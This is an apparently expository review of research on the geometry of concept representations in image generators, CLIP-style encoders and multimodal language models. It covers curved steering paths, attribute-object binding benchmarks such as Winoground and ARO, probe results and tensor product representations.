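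Some curvature in CLIP is unavoidable because its final embeddings lie on a sphere. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so three different stages can never lie on one line. The curvature can be small, though. If the first and last stages have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the middle of the shortest arc between them is off the straight line by only about 6% of the line's length. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a more general explanation, in which a continuous feature lies on a curve or surface because cosine similarity can then reflect the shortest path along it between two values. The paper tests the theory's main assumptions and predictions on language models.

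Colour is a natural candidate for a circular representation, because hue runs from red through green and blue back to red. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that hue corresponds to an angle in a plane of the generator's compressed image space, with a circular correlation of magnitude 0.69. *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) describes the corresponding structure in Flux as a double cone, like the HSL colour model, in which hue runs around an axis from black to white. A straight path between opposite hues, such as red and cyan, crosses this axis and passes through grey, which suits mixing the two colours but not moving around the colour wheel. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) notes that such studies used flat patches of colour and covered only one or two models each.

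One colour can be swapped directly for another even when hues are arranged in a circle, because only the final colour matters, not the hues in between. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that vectors for similar hues lie close together in three multimodal language models. They then measured how strongly an image's activations pointed in the "red" direction, removed that component and added the same amount of "blue". After this swap, one of the models described a red rose as blue.

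### Five stages of ageing and curling hair

For gradual edits, the path between the starting point and the endpoint does matter. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) examined this path in the image generator Flux.1 in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They wrote prompts for five ordered stages of each concept. For hair, the stages were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily, and for age they ran from preteen to elderly. Other concepts included facial expressions, weather and a caterpillar's development into a butterfly. Within each concept, the prompts differed only in the words for the stage, and every image started from the same noise.

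The researchers recorded what one block of the network adds to the vector at each image position. They chose the last of the 19 blocks in which text and image have separate streams, because removing its contribution also removed the attribute from the picture. In plots of the leading principal components, the middle stages of every concept lay away from the straight line between its first and last stages.

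In the paper's appendix, Butt and colleagues measured how far the displacement to each middle stage departs from the direction from the first to the last stage. They estimated this direction on 700 starting noises, then tested it on others and corrected for sampling noise. A residual of 0 means that the displacement lies exactly along the direction, and 1 means that it is at right angles to it. The residual exceeded 0.4 at every middle stage and was typically above 0.7.

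The measured deviations from the line are large, but the appendix overstates them. It concludes that at most 30% of the displacement to a middle stage lies along the line. If the residual compares lengths, as its description implies, a value of 0.7 leaves √(1 − 0.7²), or about 71%, of the length along the line, and 0.4 leaves 92%. The wavy hair in the earlier example, at (1, 1), has a residual of 0.71.

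Part of the deviation may also come from side effects of individual phrases, such as different clothes or lighting, rather than from a smooth curve. These side effects push a stage off the line in a direction that no other stage shares. Comparing two wordings of the same stage would show how large this effect is. Some of the sequences are also not degrees of a single property. For example, a chrysalis is not halfway between a caterpillar and a butterfly in any simple visual sense.

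### Steering along a curve

Butt and colleagues replace the fixed steering vector with a curve γ. They describe the vector for stage k as

xₖ ≈ b + γ(tₖ),

where b is the content that all the stages share and tₖ is the position of the stage along the curve. One small network, e, reads a position z = e(x) from the vector, and another turns each position into a point γ(z). Training makes γ(zⱼ) − γ(zᵢ) match the real difference xⱼ − xᵢ for every pair of stages, and penalises positions that are in the wrong order. An edit of strength α is then

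x′ = x + γ(z + α) − γ(z).

If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the constant c and the starting position cancel. The edit becomes x + αw, which is ordinary steering. In the hair example, the curve γ(z) = (z, 2z − z²) passes through all three stages, so an edit of strength 1 adds (1, 1) to straight hair and (1, −1) to wavy hair.

KANSteer is named after the Kolmogorov–Arnold networks it uses, in which each entry of γ(z) is a separate learned function of z. Despite the paper's title, the model keeps much of the linear approach. It adds a vector for the degree to the shared content, and those vectors can lie on a curve.

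The table compares it with a straight direction, with results averaged over the concepts. Directional CLIP is the cosine similarity between the change in the picture's embedding and the change in the prompt's embedding. FID compares the edited pictures with those that Flux.1 generates directly from the stage prompts, and lower is better. The last column shows how much of the real change in activations each method fails to reproduce.

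| Version of Flux.1 | Directional CLIP, line → curve | FID, line → curve | Unexplained, line → curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 1 step | 0.108 → 0.170 | 47.9 → 28.6 | 62% → 47% |
| Fast, 4 steps | 0.086 → 0.149 | 38.2 → 28.3 | 49% → 45% |
| Slower, 50 steps | 0.053 → 0.110 | 46.7 → 33.8 | 54% → 48% |
| Fast, last two stages withheld | 0.050 → 0.110 | 89.1 → 61.7 | 69% → 55% |

The researchers fitted the curve for the first three rows only once, on the one-step version, so it was not specific to one setting. Steering along a straight line tended to leave hair straight and then suddenly curl it, while steering along the curve produced wavy hair in between. The curve changed the pictures less overall on average, so the improvement didn't come from stronger edits. The last row shows that three stages give some information about the other two, though the pictures were much less realistic than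 with a curve fitted to all five.

The curve did not always do better than the straight direction. On the one-step version, the straight direction had a higher directional CLIP score for turning a spring tree into an autumn one, at 0.155 compared with 0.098. The curve also left about half of the change in activations unexplained, and in two of the three versions it reduced the unexplained part by only four to six percentage points. A bend shared by all pictures therefore accounts for less than half of what a straight line misses. Each concept used one sentence with a fixed subject, so the experiment doesn't show whether the curve for a young man's face would also work for a woman's face or a painting.

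### How far a straight line is good enough

A fixed direction is defensible as a local approximation, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Butt and colleagues reach this conclusion too. Over the full range, 25% of the variation along the learned curve was non-linear for hair and 14% for facial expressions, and these shares shrank steadily over shorter ranges. Similarly, about 21% of the variation along the curve (z, 2z − z²) is non-linear from straight to curly hair, but only 3% from straight to wavy hair.

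*Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature of artificial surfaces. The disadvantage of straight steering grew with the curvature. On strongly curved surfaces, it also grew with the strength of the edit, as the points moved further off the surface.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved a language model's activations from one weekday to another, either in a straight line or along a curve through the average activation for each day. The model's most likely answer went through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Across tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages, the model's outputs stayed on average 2.8 times closer to its normal outputs along the curve than along the straight line.

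The researchers found the same pattern in a small network that they trained to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley. The network drew a blurred or ambiguously placed car when given the midpoint of a straight line between the vectors for two positions, but following the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. The frames are better evidence than the accompanying probabilities for the car's position, because the researchers calculated the probabilities from distances between activations, which already favours a path that stays near real activations.

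A local approximation is also accurate only near the point where it was estimated. In the hair example, adding the vector (1, 1) turns straight hair into wavy hair. Adding it again leads to (2, 2), which is two units from curly hair, further than the wavy hair was.

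## Which attribute belongs to which object: the limit of simple sums

Most of the evidence so far comes from pictures and captions with one main object. Suppose instead that a scene contains a red cube and a blue sphere, and that a model represents it by adding one vector for each concept:

red + cube + blue + sphere.

If a scene is represented as a simple sum of concept vectors, a red cube and a blue sphere give red + cube + blue + sphere. A blue cube and a red sphere give the same vector, because order doesn't change a sum, so nothing computed from that vector can distinguish the two scenes. The sum omits binding, which is the representation of which attribute belongs to which object.

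In an additive code for a single object, red + cube can only mean a red cube, provided that no other colour and shape have the same sum. Ambiguity grows quickly with the number of objects. If six objects have six different colours and six different shapes, the colours and shapes can be paired in 6! = 720 ways, and all 720 scenes have the same sum.

A model can avoid the problem by adding vectors for whole objects. Write h(red, cube) for the vector that a red cube contributes. The two scenes then differ by

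[h(red, cube) + h(blue, sphere)] − [h(blue, cube) + h(red, sphere)].

This difference is zero if the object vectors are additive in colour and shape. Otherwise it is four times the interaction term of the two-by-two grid, so all the information about binding lies in the part that an additive model treats as error. An encoder can be nearly additive and still bind, because a small interaction can be enough. In the earlier grid of cars and houses, additive sums explained 96% of the variation, but a red car plus a green house gives (2, 0) + (0, 6) = (2, 6), while a green car plus a red house gives (2, 2) + (0, 2) = (2, 4).

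### Captions with the same words

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses 400 puzzles to test whether models use more than the set of words in a caption. Each puzzle has two pictures and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores all four picture-caption pairs, and it solves the puzzle if both correct pairs score higher than both wrong ones. Random scoring would solve one puzzle in six on average. None of the 2022 models, including CLIP, did much better than that.

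*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger test, ARO. In 28,748 of its cases, the wrong caption swaps the two objects' attributes, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. CLIP was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another model, BLIP, was right 88% of the time.

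Yuksekgonul and colleagues also suggest why CLIP's training doesn't fix this. Models could find an image's caption among many others nearly as well after the researchers shuffled the words. The words alone, in any order, are usually enough to identify the right caption, so models gain little from learning which attribute belongs to which object. The researchers proposed adding captions with swapped words to the training batches.

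Results on such tests can be misleading, because a model can reject a description such as "a crouched door" without seeing the picture. *Compositional Generalization in Vision-Language Models uses the Language Modality only* reports that one benchmark of this kind mostly favours pure language models. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem by using rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders, for which every colour is equally plausible. CLIP chose the right description out of five for 92% of pictures with one object, but for only 31% of pictures with two.

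That 31% is close to the expected accuracy of a model that detects which colours and shapes are present but not which colour belongs to which shape. For a red cube beside a yellow sphere, the options might be "red cube", "red sphere", "yellow cube", "blue sphere" and "red cylinder". Such a model can rule out only the last two, so it has to guess among the other three and is right a third of the time. Fine-tuning CLIP on some of the combinations raised its accuracy on those to 87%, but its accuracy on new combinations fell to 0.25%, presumably because the training had biased it towards the combinations it had seen.

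Models that process a picture and a caption together do much better. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, scored 69.75% on Winoground, compared with an earlier record of 58.75% and an estimated 85.5% for humans. On ColorSwap, where the captions swap colours, GPT-4.1 scored 91%. The paper also reports 91.4% on Winoground under a more lenient rule, which requires only that the correct way of pairing both pictures with both captions score higher overall than the wrong way. Guessing succeeds half the time under that rule, so this figure isn't comparable with the human one.

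### Each encoder binds, but in its own way

CLIP's embeddings can contain information about which attribute belongs to which object even when CLIP fails to match images with the right captions. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested the image and text encoders separately on three sets of rendered two-object scenes. When CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped, it was correct 50% to 58% of the time. Linear probes trained on image embeddings alone named the colour of a given object, such as the cube, in 95% to 99% of test scenes, and probes on caption embeddings reached 99% to 100%.

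The usual baseline for these probes, guessing among four or eight colours, is too low. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to list the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects, and probes still reached 66% on the image embeddings and 85% on the caption embeddings. The result for CLIP's images is therefore more convincing than the one for its captions. A search task also supports the image result. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings could detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes with over 80% accuracy, even with 35 objects in the picture, while matching the picture with captions stayed at chance.

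A toy example shows how both encoders can bind while matching fails. Let the first coordinate record which colours and shapes are present. The image encoder records the pairing in the second coordinate and the text encoder records it in the third:

| | Image | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Blue cube, red sphere | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) |

Each encoder separates the two scenes, but every image has an inner product of 1 with both captions. A matrix that moves the captions' third coordinate into the second changes the inner product to 2 for the right caption and 0 for the wrong one.

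Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix on swapped captions and left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose to between 94% and 97%. On the attribute part of ARO, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, close to the 71% of NegCLIP, a version of CLIP whose encoders were fine-tuned on swapped captions. The matrix made the model slightly worse at classifying single objects.

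In scenes with many objects, probes recover which attribute belongs to which object more accurately from captions than from images. As the number of objects grew, probe accuracy stayed above 80% for captions but fell from about 90% to 60% for images. *Aligning Visual Structural Compositionality in Humans & Vision-Language Models* likewise reports that the text encoders of CLIP-type models reflect relational structure reliably, while the image encoders do so only to a limited degree.

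A follow-up paper, *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, located the information about which colour belongs to which shape in CLIP's image embeddings. The researchers subtracted the average vectors for the colours and shapes in each scene. Probes could then hardly identify the individual concepts (5% accuracy, down from 94%), but they still identified whole objects 85% of the time, down from 96%. This fits the arithmetic above, since the information about binding largely remains after the additive part is removed. Probes on untrained image encoders already reached 71% on the object task, so some of this information does not come from CLIP's training.

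However, the pairings follow no simple rule. The researchers trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on objects with new combinations. Probes on the predicted embeddings usually identified the right concepts, with over 80% accuracy once the networks had been trained on more than 30% of the objects, but for image embeddings they identified the right objects at most 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have something like a separate entry for each combination. If each encoder has its own irregular entries, nothing ensures that their embeddings match for combinations that were rare in training.

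### Is the shared space itself at fault?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better training could not solve the problem. They claim to prove that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine can represent the basic content of images and also handle binding, spatial relations or negation correctly. For binding, the proof has three steps:

1. The embedding of a picture with two objects should be as similar as possible to those objects and as dissimilar as possible to all others. If the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out, the best choice is the sum of the two object vectors, rescaled to length 1.
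2. An attribute should shift an object's vector slightly towards the attribute's own vector. If red is no more typical of cubes than of spheres, the shift is the same for both.
3. The vectors for a red cube and a blue sphere therefore have the same sum as those for a blue cube and a red sphere.

The proof is correct about simple sums, but its first step assumes more than the task requires. The stated condition requires only that a picture be more similar to the objects in it than to absent ones. Many points satisfy this condition, but the proof considers only a single optimum.

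A counterexample needs only five coordinates, which stand for cube, sphere, red, blue and the pairing. The two scenes are (2, 2, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1, 1, −1), each divided by √11 to give length 1, and each caption has the same vector as its picture. Both pictures have a similarity of 0.60 to "cube" and "sphere" and 0.30 to "red" and "blue", while an absent object with its own axis would score 0. Each picture has a similarity of 1 to its own caption and 9/11, or 0.82, to the swapped one. Unit vectors and cosines can therefore represent both content and binding. Kang and colleagues show that random deviations from the sum don't restore binding, but the deviation here is systematic.

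They also say that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings cannot produce the desired properties, which is hard to reconcile with the success of Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix. The real CLIP gives different embeddings to scenes that differ only in which object has which attribute, so a matrix can use that difference.

Kang and colleagues' own fix replaces the single vector with a table of cosine similarities between every word piece in the caption and every patch of the image. They train a small network that takes this table as input.

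| Correct choices | Rendered shapes (chance 25%) | Natural colours (chance 50%) | ARO attributes (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20.2% | 63.1% | 61.8% |
| SigLIP | 13.3% | 53.6% | 48.4% |
| BLIP | 11.1% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| NegCLIP | 21.8% | 79.2% | 72.4% |
| Similarity table | 39.9% | 95.7% | 68.1% |

SigLIP did no better than CLIP, so the newer training loss did not help by itself. BLIP's 59.4% is far below the 88% that Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured on the same kind of question, probably because Kang and colleagues compared separate embeddings, while BLIP can also process an image and a caption jointly. The similarity table improved scores on all three tests, but the score on simple shapes was still poor, at 39.9%.

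### One vector for the scene or one for each patch

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much information an encoder loses by summarising a scene in one vector. They placed 18 objects in each picture, each in one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. Specifying exactly which objects are in a test picture takes 39.9 bits. They trained probes to recover the list of objects from DINOv2.

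| What the probe used | Share of the information recovered |
|---|---|
| Summary vector, linear probe | 14.3% |
| Summary vector, quadratic probe | 44.9% |
| Summary vector, deep network | 48.5% |
| All patch vectors, attention and a quadratic probe | 92.2% |

Even the linear probe's 14.3% comes mostly from identifying which colours and shapes were present. It recovered only 0.8% of the information that remained after accounting for those. This doesn't contradict the success of Koishigarina and colleagues' linear probes, because their main tests used CLIP and scenes with two objects.

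The patch vectors probably do better because most of them cover a single object, and an additive code is enough for one object. When the object was present, the probe's attention almost always peaked on the patch containing it. Multimodal language models receive vectors for all the patches, so they start with far more information about binding than a single CLIP embedding contains.

They still make mistakes in crowded scenes, and Savietto and colleagues looked for the cause in the geometry of their concept vectors. They studied Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and estimated vectors from the image activations that enter the language model. They compared three methods:

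- **Probe:** a classifier learns a direction that both selects the relevant patches and detects the concept.
- **Reduced probe:** principal component analysis compresses the probe vectors for 36 coloured shapes to ten dimensions, five for the six colours and five for the six shapes.
- **Average:** the mean activation of patches showing the concept, minus the overall mean.

To check the vectors, the researchers swapped one concept for another at every patch, as in the earlier example of the red rose. The colour test used 60 photographs, although the vectors came from simple drawings. The object test used drawings with several shapes. A swap in that test counted as a success only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still described a third object correctly.

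| Successful swaps | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Colour, reduced probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Colour, average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Object, probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Object, reduced probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Object, average | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

Averages were the most reliable overall, which fits the earlier evidence that probe weights are poor estimates of how a concept moves an activation. Savietto and colleagues take the averages' success with objects as a sign that binding in these models is additive, but the patches could also explain it. If a patch shows only a red square, adding the vectors for "blue" and "triangle" there makes a blue triangle, and the patch's position keeps it separate from everything else. The results from the reduced probes also fit this explanation. Their ten dimensions are just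 enough for separate colour and shape vectors, with no room for interactions, yet these vectors swapped whole objects nearly half the time in two of the models.

The vectors for two objects were more similar if the objects shared a colour or a shape. Savietto and colleagues then asked the models questions such as "Is there a purple heart in the image?" about drawings with 2 to 40 shapes. They grouped the drawings by the similarity between the target's vector and the closest vector of any other object. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, both when the target was present (correlations of −0.90 to −0.97) and when it was absent (−0.69 to −0.88).

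These correlations look stronger than the relation in single drawings because averaging within groups removes most of the scatter. The number of shapes could also explain them, since a drawing with 40 shapes is more likely than one with two shapes to contain a purple star or a blue heart.

Another experiment gives more specific evidence that the vectors matter. The models had to pick, from several coloured squares, the one most similar to a given colour. Their confidence depended on how clearly one square stood out. Similarity between concept vectors predicted this confidence better (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84) than distance on the colour wheel did (0.60 to 0.66).

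### Multiplying vectors to bind them

If adding vectors loses the pairing between attributes and objects, one remedy is to multiply first and then add. In the 1990s Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which combine a filler (the content) with a role (the place it occupies). The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, is the table of products of each entry in one with each entry in the other.

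Let the colours be fillers, with red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), and let the objects be roles, with cube = (1, 0) and sphere = (0, 1). Written by rows, the two scenes are

red ⊗ cube + blue ⊗ sphere = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1],

blue ⊗ cube + red ⊗ sphere = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0].

The results differ, although both scenes contain the same four concepts. Multiplying each table by the cube vector gives the colour of the cube, which is (1, 0), or red, in the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, in the second. Each table is still a sum, but of bound pairs rather than single concepts. Written as lists, the tables are the ordinary vectors (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0).

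A role-filler model can bind attributes to objects only if its roles distinguish one object from another, for example by shape or position. Lewis and colleagues tried a model for captions in which "red" filled the role of adjective and "cube" the role of noun. It scored 20% on new two-object combinations, which is chance level. Every colour in a scene has the same role in this scheme, so "red" contributes the same vector whichever object it describes, and the code is again a simple sum.

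Tensor products also need many dimensions. Eight colours and eight shapes need 16 dimensions if each has its own axis, but their tensor product needs 64, and a third factor with eight values would raise this to 512. Multiplying the vectors entry by entry instead, so that (2, 3) and (4, 5) give (8, 15), keeps the number of dimensions fixed, but the vectors for different pairs may then overlap.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* tested products of this compact kind. The researchers trained CLIP-style models from scratch on lists describing scenes with one or two objects. With 400 possible objects, the models needed training on about half of them to recognise new ones reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% to 40% was enough. A purely additive formula could predict which concepts the embeddings contained but not which objects. After the researchers added one product of all the colour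 and shape vectors in the scene, the formula could predict new objects too. Among about 500 trained models, the ones this formula fitted best also recognised new objects best.

These models recognised both concepts and objects, which is further evidence that the two need not conflict. However, they learned from clean, artificial lists that covered a far larger share of the possible combinations than web captions do.

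### Still linear, or something else?

In August 2026, Zhang and McCoy proposed tensor products as a general account of language models. They describe the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that an activation is a sum of concept vectors, and object that such a sum cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. A sum could distinguish them if each pairing of a number and a position, such as "7 in third place", were a separate concept. With 20 possible numbers and six positions, this would require 120 unrelated vectors, whereas tensor products build all 120 from 20 number vectors (fillers) and six position vectors (roles). Zhang and McCoy see their hypothesis as including the linear one and adding structure to it.

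Whether tensor products still count as linear depends on the definition of linearity. They satisfy the sparse-sum definition, with bound pairs as the dictionary entries. If the role vectors are linearly independent, linear probes also work, and changing the colour of the cube shifts the embedding by the same vector whatever else is in the scene. But there may be no common direction for "red". The shift from blue to red is (red − blue) ⊗ cube for a cube and (red − blue) ⊗ sphere for a sphere. The cosine similarity of these two shifts equals that of the two role vectors, which is zero in the example above.

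In an intermediate case, with cube = (0.8, 0.6) and sphere = (0.6, 0.8), the two shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so "red" has nearly the same direction for both objects. But the two scenes, which were at right angles before, also have a similarity of 0.96, and a little noise could cause one to be mistaken for the other. In this code, the more widely a concept direction applies, the harder it is to tell the pairings apart. Savietto and colleagues suggest that a similar trade-off causes the models' errors in visual search.

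Zhang and McCoy's good fits don't by themselves favour tensor products over plain addition. Their test sentences had one slot each for subject, verb and object, and a sum of one vector per slot is an ordinary additive decomposition. A tensor product also requires "actor" as subject and "actor" as object to share a filler vector. When the researchers edited activations, they used filler vectors with 128 entries for only 82 words, enough to reproduce any additive decomposition exactly. The effects of their edits correlated above 0.999 with those of copying activations from another sentence, but an unrestricted additive model could have done the same.

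Predicting combinations that were missing from the training data is a better test, because separate vectors for each pair give no basis for predicting new pairs. Zhang and McCoy report successful predictions in an exploratory experiment.

The evidence from image encoders is less favourable. Linear probes on DINOv2's summary vector recovered almost nothing about the pairings in Huang and colleagues' 64 coloured shapes. Recovering them took quadratic probes. If the vector were a sum of distinct bound pairs, a linear probe could detect each coloured shape. The product formula that fitted the models trained from scratch also failed on pretrained CLIP and DINOv2. It predicted which concepts a new scene contained, but its accuracy on the objects was close to zero.
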